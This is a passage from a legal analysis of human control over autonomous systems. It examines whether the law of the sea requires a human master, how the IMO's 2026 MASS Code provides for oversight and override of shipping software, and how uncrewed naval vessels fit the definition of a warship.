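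Waymo may have been right about the averages. Its figures for pedestrians are among its best, so people outside the taxis seem to share fully in the benefit, and nobody asks them to consent to human drivers either. But the total risk can fall while particular people face a new risk, and the children at the bus stop are entitled to more than the assurance that other pedestrians are safer. Another problem is that Waymo was judging whether the risk was acceptable while making money from the rides.

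A driver at the wheel would not solve that problem, because the children would not have chosen the driver. They need a public body that can examine the evidence and refuse permission on their behalf. California's regulator had that power over freeways. Texas law leaves the regulation of driverless cars to the state, so the school district could only make a request.

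## The ship's master: does the law of the sea already require human control?

States amended the Vienna Convention to allow cars without a driver, but they have not amended its nearest equivalent for ships. Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the 1982 treaty on states' rights and duties at sea, requires a state to ensure that each ship flying its flag is "in the charge of a master and officers". Mandrioli, a lawyer at the University of Milan, argues from this and similar rules that the law of the sea may already require meaningful human control. If so, the requirement would apply to autonomous ships without any analogy with weapons.

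### Custom and the rules on crews

Mandrioli first looks for a customary rule and finds none emerging, because no government or international organisation had claimed that a principle of meaningful human control applied to navigation. The Martens Clause, which some lawyers use to fill the same gap for weapons, is part of the law of armed conflict.

Mandrioli also mentions a survey in which the principle might have come up but did not, a 2017 questionnaire on uncrewed ships from the Comité Maritime International (CMI). Mandrioli describes it as a survey of states, but the CMI is a non-governmental body and sent the questions to national associations of maritime lawyers (University of Southampton, 2017). The answers are therefore useful evidence of how lawyers read the rules, but neither their content nor their omissions show what governments believe.

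Stępień (2024) reports in *Navigating New Waters* that governments on the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee agreed in June 2023 that every autonomous ship must have a human master in charge, whatever its level of autonomy. This is weak evidence of customary law, because the committee was preparing a non-mandatory code, and a state can consider a master prudent without believing that the law already requires one. The committee also acknowledged that interpreting UNCLOS was up to the states party to that convention.

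Mandrioli then turns to treaty rules that presuppose people on ships:

- UNCLOS Article 94(3) requires states to take the measures necessary for safety at sea, including measures on manning and the training of crews.
- Regulation V/14 of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, requires ships to be "sufficiently and efficiently manned".
- The collision regulations, known as COLREGs, require a proper lookout (Rule 5) and "due regard to the observance of good seamanship" when avoiding a collision (Rule 8). Rule 2 makes owners, masters and crews answerable for neglecting the precautions that seamen ordinarily take.

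According to Mandrioli, these rules all exist to make navigation safe. Their drafters relied on people because no ship could sail safely without them, so an uncrewed ship is objectionable only if it is less safe than a crewed one. Anyone who derives a requirement of human control from these rules is assuming what needs to be proved.

The Belgian answer to the survey, published by the CMI (2018), takes the same view. It says that Article 94 was not written to give seamen job security, and it treats the lookout and good seamanship as means to an end. If cameras and other sensors do the job at least as well as a person on board, that end is met. This may be hard to achieve because, as Albrecht and colleagues point out, sailors notice odd vibrations, unusual noises and the way a ship responds to the sea, which current sensors cannot fully capture. But this objection is about safety, and better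 sensors would remove it.

Mandrioli's argument does not entitle states to ignore a rule's wording whenever a machine serves its purpose. Driving at 150 km/h breaks the speed limit even if the driver can prove that the car is perfectly safe at that speed. The Belgian lawyers concede that uncrewed ships are difficult to reconcile with the text of Article 94, though not with its purpose. So the argument shows that the rules on crews contain no general principle of human control. A particular uncrewed ship might still breach one of those rules until states agree on a new interpretation or change the text.

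### Why the master might be different

Mandrioli finds the rules on the master more promising. SOLAS, for example, makes the master responsible for sending danger messages and helping people in distress. UNCLOS mentions the master in its articles on criminal jurisdiction, rescue and pollution. Together, these provisions describe one individual who has the final say during the voyage and is responsible for it.

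Mandrioli therefore distinguishes the rules on crews from those on the master. The crew rules require people as a means to safety, so a better means could replace them. The rules on the master are meant to give an individual control of the ship, and no machine can achieve that, however well it navigates. Mandrioli adds that only humans can be accountable for what they do, but goes no further than concluding that it is "not absurd" to read the present law as requiring meaningful human control.

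The text of UNCLOS does not support this distinction very well. Article 94(3) requires measures "necessary to ensure safety at sea", and Article 94(4), which begins "Such measures shall include", lists the duty to put a master in charge alongside the duties to have the ship surveyed and to carry suitable charts. On its face, then, the master is another safety measure, and if the purpose of safety is enough to set aside the rules on crews, it should be enough to set aside this one too.

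Some other provisions are even less help. Article 97 limits which states may prosecute or discipline "the master or any other person in the service of the ship" after a collision on the high seas. It assumes that a ship has a master, just as the lookout rule assumes that someone can see. Mandrioli's own objection to reading too much into old assumptions therefore applies here.

Accountability does not require a master either. According to the CMI answer, Belgian courts generally presume that a ship which breaks the collision regulations was at fault, and a malfunction is not normally a defence. The owner would have to compensate the victims and could then try to recover the money from the software's manufacturer. The Belgian lawyers warn against appointing a master to an autonomous ship merely to have a scapegoat. Elish's "moral crumple zone" describes the same worry for pilots and safety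 drivers.

A narrower version of Mandrioli's argument survives these objections because it rests only on the treaty's wording. Article 94(4)(b) requires a master with appropriate qualifications, in particular in seamanship, navigation, communications and marine engineering. In 1982 that could only mean a trained human being, and this is still the ordinary meaning. A treaty's purpose can help settle what an unclear term covers, such as whether a master may work from an office, but it can hardly remove the requirement to have a master.

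Fenton and Chapsos (2023) write in *Ships without crews* that maritime law developed on an "almost completely unwritten" assumption that ships have human masters and crews on board. That description fits the assumption that they are on board, but it is less accurate about the master, because UNCLOS explicitly requires ships to have one.

States have not settled the point. Stępień reports that when the IMO's Legal Committee discussed it in March 2023, most delegations thought UNCLOS was no barrier to autonomous ships, while others disagreed. Argentina had warned a few months earlier that a code covering every type of autonomous ship would face considerable difficulty under Article 94. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a delegation that expects every autonomous ship to have a master somewhere can consistently say both that Article 94 requires a master and that it doesn't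 prevent the use of autonomous ships.

An operator might try to escape the rule by arguing that a vessel with no crew is not a "ship". In *Unmanned Ships*, the Australian and New Zealand association MLAANZ thought it uncertain whether an uncrewed cargo ship would count as a "vessel" under Australian shipping law. But Veal and Tsimplis, in *The Integration of Unmanned Ships into the Lex Maritima*, find that the usual definitions do not expressly require seafarers on board. Winning the argument would also put the vessel's navigation rights in doubt. According to Veal, Tsimplis and Serdy, in *The legal status and operation of unmanned maritime vehicles*, it is unclear whether craft that are not ships have any right to navigate in waters under other states' jurisdiction, which a merchant vessel must cross to reach a foreign port.

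### From a master to a master in control

Even if the law requires a ship to have a human master, that rule does not specify how much control the master must have, which is mostly what the weapons requirement is about. If the rule requires only that a master exist, an owner could comply by naming someone on a certificate who has no control over the ship.

The CMI questionnaire asked whether the master could be someone "responsible on paper" but not immediately involved in operating the ship. The Belgian lawyers said no, because being responsible is different from being in control. Belgian law defines the master as whoever is charged with control of the vessel or actually exercises it. This definition excludes someone who is only named on the certificate, but perhaps not someone who has been given control and never uses it.

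Ordinary practice at sea suggests that a master does not need to exercise control very often. On a long voyage the master sleeps while an officer keeps watch, and the ship remains in the master's charge. One could argue that a master ashore may likewise leave the steering to software, if something wakes them in time. The comparison is imperfect because the officer on watch is also a qualified human, and Article 94(4)(b) requires officers as well as a master. Still, it shows that a master can be "in charge" without making every decision. The old Vienna Convention was stricter, because it required a driver who could control the car "at all times".

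Albrecht and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which control is meaningful only if a person takes a real part in every ethically weighty decision and knows enough to assess it. Approval by reflex does not count. Slow data links make this standard harder to meet at sea, because a master ashore may have only a fraction of the information available on the bridge. They conclude that such control is incompatible with the highest levels of autonomy, but concede that once someone has clearly shown a highly autonomous ship to be safe, it is difficult to say what ethical barrier would remain. Their standard is therefore optional for merchant ships in a way that it is not for weapons.

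The master's existing duties are a better source for a standard, because whoever holds the post must be able to carry them out. The duty to warn others of dangerous ice requires a master to learn about the ice, and the duty to go to the aid of a sinking boat requires the ability to change course. SOLAS regulation V/34-1 also prohibits the owner, the operating company or anyone else from preventing a decision that the master's professional judgement finds necessary for safety of life at sea or protection of the marine environment. A master therefore needs information, a working means of command and the authority to overrule the employer. Crootof wanted existing humanitarian law to set a minimum for control over weapons, and the master's duties could set one for control over ships.

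A German driverless car must refuse its technical supervisor's instruction if carrying it out would endanger people. Under this minimum, a company that programmed a ship to refuse its master in the same way might well breach regulation V/34-1, even if the software was right. The regulation protects a person's judgement, and it comes closer than anything else in the merchant shipping treaties to what campaigners want for weapons. But it may also exist for safety, since its obvious target is the owner who orders a master to sail into a storm to save money.

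### On board, ashore or at a keyboard

The reach of the requirement depends on who can count as the master. If the master must be on board, every cargo ship must sail with someone aboard. Mandrioli lists Johan Schelin and Eric Van Hooydonk as dissenters from the majority view that an operator ashore can be master, and the law gives them some support. Belgian law, as the survey answer described it, required the master to be aboard when a ship entered or left port. The STCW Convention, which sets standards for training and watchkeeping, requires watchkeeping officers to be physically present on the bridge. Some emergencies are also impossible to handle from shore. The Belgian lawyers wondered how a remote controller could get a damage-control party to a ship in mid-ocean in time to help.

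Most scholars Mandrioli cites, including Natalie Klein and Simon Baughen, accept that the master may be ashore, as does the CMI's working group. UNCLOS requires a master but does not state where the master must be. The Belgian lawyers suggest that a remote control room could count as the "bridge". They would still require the controller to hold a seagoing master's certificates, and they favour limits on working hours. The IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* confirms that the 2026 code also allows the master to be off the ship.

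The most permissive view, which Joel Coito has raised as a hypothesis, is that the programmer of a fully autonomous ship could be its master. The three views have different consequences for an empty ship:

| Who can be master | Remotely controlled (Degree three) | Fully autonomous (Degree four) |
|---|---|---|
| Only someone on board | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Someone on board or ashore | Lawful | Unlawful, according to Mandrioli |
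| The programmer too | Lawful | Lawful |

The middle entry in the last column is too strict. The IMO's definition of Degree four doesn't rule out a person ashore who watches the ship and can take over, although Mandrioli assumes that nobody is in charge of a fully autonomous ship, even from shore. If a master may sleep while an officer steers, a person watching from shore could plausibly be in charge too, and only an unsupervised ship would have no master.

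Mandrioli regards the choice between the three as entirely open because states have given so little indication of their views. The programmer can be ruled out with some confidence, though the term can refer to two different people. The Belgian lawyers took it to mean whoever enters the destination and route before departure, and doubted that this person is in control during the voyage. Mandrioli means the author of the decision-making software, who may have left the company years ago and may never have seen the ship. Neither is in charge of the ship when a collision happens. If writing the code were enough, one engineer could be master of every vessel in a fleet, and, as Mandrioli says, the requirement would lose its force.

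Whether the master must be on board or can be ashore is a closer question. The word "master" can mean either, so here the rule can reasonably be interpreted by its purpose. Safety favours whichever arrangement works better on a given ship. The duty of rescue is the hardest one to meet with nobody on board.

### A sinking boat and an empty ship

Suppose a fishing boat with six people on board is sinking. The nearest vessel is an uncrewed cargo ship 15 nautical miles away, which could arrive in an hour. The next nearest would take four hours.

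Three treaties cover the master's duty to help people in distress at sea. UNCLOS Article 98 obliges states to require masters to go "with all possible speed" to people in distress, as far as this can reasonably be expected of them and poses no serious danger to the ship, crew or passengers. SOLAS regulation V/33 imposes the duty directly on any master who learns of the distress from any source and whose ship is in a position to help. A master who decides not to go must record the reason in the logbook. Article 10 of the 1989 Salvage Convention also binds "every master" to help anyone in danger of being lost at sea.

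If a master has to be on board, the cargo ship should not have sailed without one. That doesn't help the six people tonight, but enforcing the rule would have put a crew within an hour of them.

The duties make reasonable sense when the master is ashore. The distress call reaches the control room, and the master turns the ship toward the boat in distress. On arrival, the ship can shelter the boat from the waves, light the water and release life rafts, if it carries any. But nobody is aboard to climb down and lift out someone who is too cold to hold a rope.

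The CMI questionnaire asked whether an operator could use the lack of a crew as an excuse for not going to a rescue at all. The Belgian lawyers thought so, at least where the ship could do nothing useful. They reasoned that if a state allows a ship to sail without a crew, nobody should be liable for help the ship cannot give. This seems fair to the master but much too generous to the owner, who could avoid rescues by ordering ships without rafts or ladders. *(No) Help in Sight*, a paper on uncrewed ships and the duty to assist, argues that designers must consider the duty from an early stage so that the ship has the technical means to meet it. The IMO took a similar position in June 2025, deciding that uncrewed ships should be capable of assisting people in distress (Marine Link's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025)).

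The master's duties don't make sense if the programmer is the master. SOLAS requires a master who receives information about people in distress to go to their aid, but the programmer is at home and receives no such information. The programmer could, however, have written software that sends the ship toward every distress signal within range. If it worked, it would help the people in distress as much as a captain would. To that extent, the master's duty is only a means to rescue, and a machine could serve that purpose.

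But the treaties leave some of the decision to judgement. A tanker full of petrol may make things worse by approaching a burning boat. Two boats may call at once, and a distress call may be a pirates' trap. Software might follow rules for such cases well, but it is hard to hold anyone responsible under the treaties if it wrongly decides to sail on. Under Article 10(3) of the Salvage Convention, the owner is not liable for the master's failure to give assistance. The drafters put this duty on an individual and deliberately exempted the company from liability, so the Belgian argument that victims can always turn to the owner is weakest here. If the ship has no master, nobody has broken the duty under the treaty. A state could probably impose a separate duty on owners in its own law, but the convention does not oblige it to.

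So the duty to rescue supports Mandrioli's conclusion better than the general claim about accountability does. A master ashore also depends on the satellite link to carry out that duty. If the link fails for three hours, the master may not hear of the fishing boat until after it has sunk. A driverless taxi that loses contact with its helpers can pull over and wait, but a ship in heavy seas may be in more danger if it stops. While the link is down, somebody still holds the title of master, but nobody is in charge of the ship by the standard the duties imply.

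## The 2026 shipping code: a human master for every autonomous ship

In May 2026, governments in the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) through resolution MSC.595(111). Under the code, every autonomous ship should have a human master "regardless of the mode of operation", with the means to intervene when necessary, so having programmed the ship beforehand is not enough. The master may be on board or in a remote operations centre, a place away from the ship where people can operate some or all of its functions.

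The code took effect on 1 July 2026, but no government has to apply it yet. The drafters used "should" throughout and designed the text so that it could become mandatory later. The word was also a problem in the weapons talks. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 3 September why a paragraph covering the manufacture of weapons, among other things, had to be removed. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. The shipping code largely avoids this problem because it supplements SOLAS, whose requirements still bind the ship.

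The code covers cargo ships to which the first chapter of SOLAS applies, generally those of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. It excludes high-speed craft, warships and other government ships in non-commercial service. *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026) reports that the IMO has put off the question of passenger ships. A cargo ship with advanced automation falls under the code only if it has autonomous or remotely operated technology that supplements or replaces the crew's work, and the state where it is registered considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient.

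### What the master and operators must be able to do

The code describes human oversight in more detail than the older treaties do. The people who manage the ship's operations should be able to understand what the system reports, supervise the system, verify its decisions where appropriate, and override it. They should also have "ample time and sufficient information" to work out what is happening before they take control.

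A separate provision on controllability sets out matching tasks for software designers. The software should supply accurate and unambiguous information, let operators check at any time whether it is performing properly, and confirm that it has received their instructions. Operators should be able to take over quickly enough to minimise risk. A ship could therefore fall short of the code even if it never had a collision. A lift would also fall short, because nobody is in a position to check its decisions while it runs, yet it passes the Delft philosophers' test.

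The override should be simple to operate, independent of the system it controls, and immediate. The software needs the master's approval before it uses or changes a voyage plan, but it may steer and avoid collisions by itself within that plan. The company's safety procedures should preserve the master's overriding authority. A German driverless car, by contrast, must refuse dangerous instructions, which is safer when the human is wrong and the machine is right. The code relies on the master knowing enough to make such cases rare.

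Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any time. A new master needs enough time to become familiar with the ship and the control centre before taking command. The ship must not be controllable from two places at once, and both the ship and the centre should show clearly who has control.

Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those the STCW Convention requires of seafarers. The code lets a government treat the control centre as directly associated with the bridge, much as the Belgian lawyers suggested, so that watchkeeping rules can apply there. A government may also count experience in a control centre as sea service when an operator renews a certificate. Some masters might therefore keep their certificates for years without going to sea, although much of the case for requiring a seafarer rests on the judgement people gain at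 sea.

One provision on the master's location needs repair before it becomes binding. It says that if there are "crew or persons on board", the master should be on board too. If an uncrewed ship rescued six people from a sinking fishing boat, the provision would then call for its master, who is ashore, to be on board. The drafters can hardly have meant this, because another chapter says that rescued people should be able to communicate with the control centre. The provision may also discourage owners from keeping any crew on board. An owner who wants to keep two engineers on the ship must send a master with them, so it may be cheaper to send nobody.

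### The code beside the weapons proposals

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS gives the fullest list of measures for human control of weapons, though states weakened or removed some of them before September. Most have a counterpart in the shipping code:

| Subject | Weapons draft, December 2025 | Shipping code | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | A responsible chain of command | One human master at a time | Yes, and stricter at sea |
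| Limits on use | Types of target, duration, area, number of engagements | Area, weather, traffic, mode of operation | Yes |
| Changing the task | No significant change without human intervention | No change to the voyage plan without the master's approval | Yes |
| Stopping | Deactivation, self-destruction or self-neutralisation | Override and fallback states | Partly |
| Understanding | Testing, training, clear interfaces | The same, and explainable software | Yes, and stricter at sea |
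| Too much trust in the machine | Measures against automation bias | Watch duties that keep people attentive | Partly |
| Investigation | Internal procedures for incidents | Detailed logs, available to outside investigators | Yes, and stricter at sea |
| Legal and ethical assessment of an attack | A human makes it | Nothing | No |

The campaign against autonomous weapons cares most about the last row. Cargo ships don't carry out attacks, so the code doesn't need such an assessment.

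The row on stopping differs because a weapon that has lost contact with its operator can destroy itself or become inert, but a loaded cargo ship cannot. The code therefore provides for *fallback states*, which designers choose in advance for when the ship can no longer stay within the limits of its approved operation. A fallback state might be slowing down or anchoring, and it should avoid harm to people, other ships and the environment until normal operation resumes. A ship may need more than one, since anchoring doesn't work in deep water.

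The shipping code sets a higher standard of understanding than the weapons text that states adopted four months later. Under the code, the relevant personnel should *have* an appropriate understanding of the technology. In September the chair of the weapons talks changed the corresponding passage so that people only had to be *able* to understand a weapon's use and effects, telling the United Nations meeting that actual understanding is difficult to ensure. It is just as difficult to ensure on a ship, so the texts more likely differ because shipping companies do not have to hide their methods from an enemy.

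### Whether the IMO borrowed from the weapons debate

The similarities do not show that the IMO copied the weapons proposals. The code refers to the IMO's own guidelines on safety goals, crewing and bridge alarms, and to industrial standards for software. It does not use the phrase "meaningful human control" or cite the Geneva talks. The human master comes from centuries of maritime practice, and by June 2023 the committee had agreed to keep one. If the drafters borrowed the term "operational design domain", they probably took it from the car industry.

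One passage, however, matches a military text almost exactly. Under the IMO's principle on transparent software, staff should have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". The same words appear in the ethical principles for AI that the US Department of Defense adopted in February 2020. The rest of the sentence is the same too, except that the Pentagon wrote "AI capabilities" and the code has "autonomous capabilities". Other passages in the same chapter closely resemble UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI.

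So the drafters borrowed the sentence from the military, either directly or through another document that had already copied it. But the Pentagon's principles cover all its AI, including software for maintenance and logistics, and the borrowed principle is about understanding a system, not about who decides to use force. The drafters seem to have collected useful sentences about trustworthy software and added them to shipping's existing rule on the master. The code therefore mainly updates the maritime equivalent of human control, and it gives little support to the claim that the weapons requirement has spread to ships.

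### Autonomous systems that need a human ready

The code defines a system as autonomous if, under specified conditions, it can determine what to do "without human intervention". Yet the people responsible for the ship should "always be able and prepared" to take over from it. Friedman (2026), discussing a late draft in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction here and doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice.

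The two provisions can be reconciled. The definition describes what the equipment can do while the specified conditions last, and the operator must be ready for when they end. A Level 3 car works the same way. The code counts supervision as a form of control, so it does not require constant steering from ashore. Friedman also asks whether the software ashore could serve as the remote operator. The adopted text defines a remote operator as a "qualified person", so software cannot hold that post, although it may perform many of the tasks.

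The practical difficulty is harder to solve, because nobody can promise that operators will be able to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task", as they are supposed to. Ships' officers, too, can become complacent when they rely on automation, as they did on the *Royal Majesty*. The code asks companies to design watchkeeping so that operators stay attentive, but it does not specify how.

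The duty also limits the savings from autonomous ships. If each ship needs a qualified person permanently on watch ashore, the owner saves on cabins and food but much less on wages. The obvious way to save more is to have each person watch several ships, but that makes it harder to be ready for any one of them.

### Responsible without the means to act

A master can be responsible for a ship and still be unable to control it. Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, calls this a "capability gap" and distinguishes it from a responsibility gap. In a capability gap, someone has to answer for harm that they lacked the information, time, authority or means to prevent.

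The distinction is useful because the usual remedy for a responsibility gap can cause a capability gap. A government can quickly appoint a master for every autonomous ship so that someone is in charge, but it takes much longer to build a control centre where that master can do the job. Until the centre exists, the master risks becoming Elish's "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

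Leite Neves da Luz breaks control down into four dimensions:

- **Epistemic:** the master gets accurate and intelligible information about the ship, its surroundings and the reasons for the software's proposals.
- **Temporal:** enough time remains for the master to use that information and intervene.
- **Organisational:** everybody knows who may give orders, including when one centre handles several ships.
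- **Evidentiary:** investigators can reconstruct afterwards what happened and whether an intervention was realistically possible.

The fourth dimension helps decide whether blame is fair, but it gives the master no control during the voyage, since a log cannot stop a collision. Without data like those from the Tempe car, a court would have to guess who could have prevented the accident, and it could easily guess the person named on the certificate.

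The code calls for logs detailed enough to restore a complete record of operations, including automated decisions, but the minimum storage period is only 30 days. That is probably enough after a collision, which is hard to miss, as long as someone secures the data promptly. It is less adequate for near misses. A long voyage can last more than a month, so a fisherman who complains after returning to port may find that the record is gone.

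The four dimensions are more useful than asking whether a human is "in the loop", because each can be checked separately. For example, someone can measure how long an override takes, or ask an operator to explain what the software is about to do. However, Leite Neves da Luz does not present the dimensions as a legal test, and the code leaves liability to other law.

### Twelve minutes at sea

Ships differ most clearly from cars in how much time there is before a collision. If two ships, each travelling at 15 knots, approach head-on, the distance between them shrinks by 30 nautical miles an hour. From six nautical miles apart, they will meet in 12 minutes, compared with less than six seconds at Tempe.

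If the ship must begin its turn while the other is still two miles away, the last four of the 12 minutes are too late to act. If the software also takes two minutes to detect that it cannot resolve the situation and raise an alarm, the operator has six minutes to understand the problem and respond. That is a short time to take over an unfamiliar ship, but it should be enough for a trained officer who has been following the voyage.

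Human supervision can therefore improve safety at sea in cases where it would be useless on the road. An officer ashore can check the radar, radio the other ship and order a turn. Legislators who value human control only for the safety it provides thus have a better reason to require a human supervisor for a cargo ship than for a taxi.

This argument is weaker in some waters. A ship may not detect a small wooden boat until it is one mile away. If the boat is drifting, a ship moving at 15 knots will reach it in four minutes and may need all of that time to turn. Close to a quay there is even less time, since a ship moving at six knots covers 200 metres in about 65 seconds. The software may also wrongly classify the situation as safe and raise no alarm. The operator then has the full 12 minutes, but must notice the error unprompted.

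### One master, four ships and a lost link

The code allows only one master per ship at a time, but does not limit a master to one ship. A control centre that runs several ships should have a crewing document for each ship and a master plan for watchkeeping. Every government that issued one of those documents must approve the plan. If a centre approved for one ship takes on a second, the government may need to review that approval.

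Suppose one master has four ships, and each needs the master's attention for ten minutes at random times, about once every ten hours. Together they need it about ten times a day. While the master is dealing with one ship, the chance that another will need attention within the same ten minutes is 3 × 1/10 × 1/6, or 5%. Two ships will therefore need the master at once roughly every other day. With 12 minutes available, this may often be tolerable, particularly if other operators can deal with the second ship.

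Emergencies are more difficult. When an emergency alarm sounds, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the affected ship until the emergency is over. Someone else then has to command the other three. But a new master is supposed to have enough time to get to know a ship before taking command, and in an emergency there may be no time for that. A centre could solve this by keeping a second master on duty who already knows all four ships. That costs money, so a binding rule should specify it.

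The calculation also assumes that the ships get into difficulty independently, but all four could run the same software, as Waymo's taxis do, or depend on the same satellite. Under the code, the connection should survive any single failure, but suppose a second failure cuts the link to all four ships when one is six miles from an approaching vessel. That ship should enter a fallback state if necessary and notify its operators, but the notification cannot reach them. The master's four screens are frozen, so the master cannot tell which ship needs help first.

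For the next 12 minutes the software runs the ship without human input. If its fallback state is only to stop, this may surprise whoever is navigating the other vessel, because the collision regulations require both ships to turn to starboard when they meet head-on. A good fallback state would turn the ship first and then slow it down. The people who designed and approved that response influence the outcome more than the master does, but under the code the master remains responsible for the safe operation of the ship "at all times".

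It would be fair to hold the master responsible for earlier choices, such as accepting a route with known gaps in satellite coverage, but not for the turn itself. A mandatory code could make this explicit by holding the company responsible for the ship's conduct while the link is down, unless the master had good reason to refuse the voyage. A human would still be in charge for most of the journey, though not all of it.

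### Ships in service and the trial phase

Few ships yet provide evidence of how well any of this works. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships is limited, although a growing number are completing successful trials. The best-known autonomous cargo ship, the *Yara Birkeland*, began carrying fertiliser along a short stretch of the Norwegian coast in 2022 with a crew on board, and its owner planned about two years of testing before removing the crew. Also in 2022, Japan's MEGURI2040 programme sent the container ship *Suzaku* on a round trip of about 790 kilometres between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay. Software navigated more than 95% of the time, but this ship also had a crew on board.

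Trials like these are good evidence about the software but poor evidence about remote command. Under the new code, a ship with a crew should also have its master on board, so a trial with a crew does not test whether a master ashore can cope. Both routes were also domestic, while the code is written for international voyages. A government can apply it to domestic voyages too, but a domestic trial will not show what happens when a ship registered in one country, with its master in a second, approaches the coast of a third.

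The IMO plans to collect better evidence in what it calls an experience-building phase. Its Maritime Safety Committee is scheduled to consider the framework for this phase in December 2026. Delegates are to discuss what data to collect and what kinds of evidence to accept, according to the industry association Shipping Australia. The association argues that the phase should be a stress test of the code, not a passive reporting exercise.

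The IMO would learn very little from counting accidents. Suppose an ordinary cargo ship has a serious accident once every 50 years on average, and 20 autonomous ships take part for two years. If they are exactly as safe as ordinary ships, they have a 45% chance of having no serious accident. If they are twice as dangerous, the chance is still 20%, so a clean record could not distinguish between these two levels of safety.

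Leite Neves da Luz proposes deliberately testing difficult situations, including handovers between control centres, weak connections, simultaneous alarms from several ships and overrides under time pressure. Near misses and failed interventions may reveal more than uneventful voyages because they show when a master can no longer use their authority. This is the right approach, and it would produce the evidence needed to decide how many ships one master can safely command. But companies have little reason to report their failures voluntarily, so the framework will need to protect those that do or require all participants to report.

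IMO intends to develop the mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force through SOLAS on 1 January 2032. The weapons talks have no comparable date. Morgan already describes the master's ability to intervene as a "hard condition", but until the mandatory code takes effect, it is binding only where a government chooses to make it so. If the mandatory code keeps the provision, cargo ships will be legally required to have a human who can intervene.

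## Uncrewed naval vessels: both sets of rules on one ship

In June 2026 a Corsair, a 24-foot American drone boat, helped recover two crew members of an army helicopter that had gone down near the Strait of Hormuz. A month later, three Corsairs loaded with explosives struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas, an Iranian naval base. Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026) reports that American forces had never used sea drones in combat before. Fletcher's *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year* (2026) reports that the Navy's fleet of small uncrewed boats grew from four to hundreds during 2025.

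Operators of an uncrewed naval vessel have to follow the collision regulations when they sail it and the law of war when they attack with it. Because both sets of rules apply to the same vessel, and sometimes to the same software, it is possible to see which demands for human control come from sailing and which come from attacking.

### What sailing requires

The collision regulations bind warships too. Navies may depart from the rules on lights and signals in some cases, but not from the rules on steering. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* notes that legal scholars still debate whether a craft with nobody aboard is a "vessel". The regulations define a vessel as any watercraft that people can use for transport on water. This definition seems to cover a Corsair, which can carry 1,000 pounds for more than 1,000 nautical miles.

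Sailing a naval vessel therefore requires a proper lookout and good seamanship, and a machine might provide both. The stricter rules for merchant ships do not apply. SOLAS exempts warships from its provisions on crewing and on the master's authority, and the IMO code excludes warships and naval auxiliaries. UNCLOS still requires ships in general to have a master and officers, a requirement that a naval commander presumably satisfies. International rules therefore specify human control over navigation in less detail for an uncrewed warship than for a cargo ship of the same size. The rules differ because navies insist on regulating themselves, and no one has found naval ships to be safer.

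### The definition of a warship

A separate rule in UNCLOS, Article 29, requires a warship to belong to a state's armed forces, carry marks of its nationality, have a commissioned officer in command, and be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

These conditions go back to the abolition of privateering in 1856. Privateers were private ships that governments licensed to attack enemy vessels. In 1907 states agreed on how a merchant ship could lawfully become a warship, and Article 29 built on those conditions. Marine Technology News (2025) argues that Article 29 was not meant to put crews on warships, since everyone assumed warships would have them.

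*From technology to law* nevertheless concludes that the crew must be physically on board, so an empty vessel cannot be a warship. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, also thought uncrewed craft were unlikely to qualify. The US Navy disagrees. Its handbook allows both the commander and the crew to be elsewhere, according to the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022). The Chinese think tank SCSPI, in *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, calls this an egregious attempt to make international law unilaterally.

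The wording of Article 29 does not settle the dispute. It doesn't include "on board", but in 1982 a ship manned by a crew meant a ship with people on it. *From technology to law* accepts that an officer ashore can be in command, because no definition of command requires the officer to be on the ship. There seems to be little reason to read "manned" so much more strictly. If the aim was to keep private fighters out of naval war, military discipline over operators ashore serves that aim as well as discipline over sailors. The American reading is therefore defensible as long as the operators are members of the armed forces. A boat operated only by contractors would not qualify as a warship on either reading.

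But neither reading requires much *control*. *From technology to law* would accept a vessel as a warship if the only people aboard were operating its guns. The Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025) describes an American-published guide to naval law under which even a vessel that "operates independently of human decision-making" can have an officer in command and a crew ashore. Article 29 rules out software as the commander, since only people can be officers, but it does not specify what the officer must know about an attack or be able to stop.

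### What depends on the definition

If a drone boat is not a warship, the main alternative is to treat it as a weapon, like a torpedo. *From technology to law* sets out the consequences:

| Situation | Warship | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Another state wants to seize it in peacetime | It has immunity | It has no immunity merely as a weapon |
| It enters foreign territorial waters | It generally has a right of innocent passage | It has no right of passage |
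| Another state attacks it | This may justify self-defence | This may be unlawful, but is not in itself an armed attack |
| It is used in war | It may attack, search merchant ships and enforce a blockade | Its state may attack with it |

Immunity depends less on Article 29 than the table suggests, because UNCLOS also gives immunity to other government ships on non-commercial service, which need no commissioned officer. In December 2016 a Chinese warship seized an American underwater drone that was working with the survey ship *Bowditch*. According to Schmitt and Goddard, the United States demanded it back as a "sovereign immune vessel", and China returned it about five days later.

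The right to attack is more closely tied to warship status. Under the American handbook, an uncrewed vessel may take part in hostilities only if the Navy has designated it as a warship or launched it from one. Ukraine's Magura boats reportedly sank three Russian vessels in 2024, although Ukraine calls them naval drones or weapons and there is no public evidence that it has registered them as ships. If the boats are weapons, Ukraine's armed forces are the attacker, as they would be if they fired a missile from the coast. A Magura has no right to stop and search a merchant ship, and with nobody aboard it could hardly do so.

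A navy can therefore avoid the dispute over crews by calling its boat a weapon, but the law of war governs any attack made with it, whatever the boat's status.

### From San Diego to the Gulf

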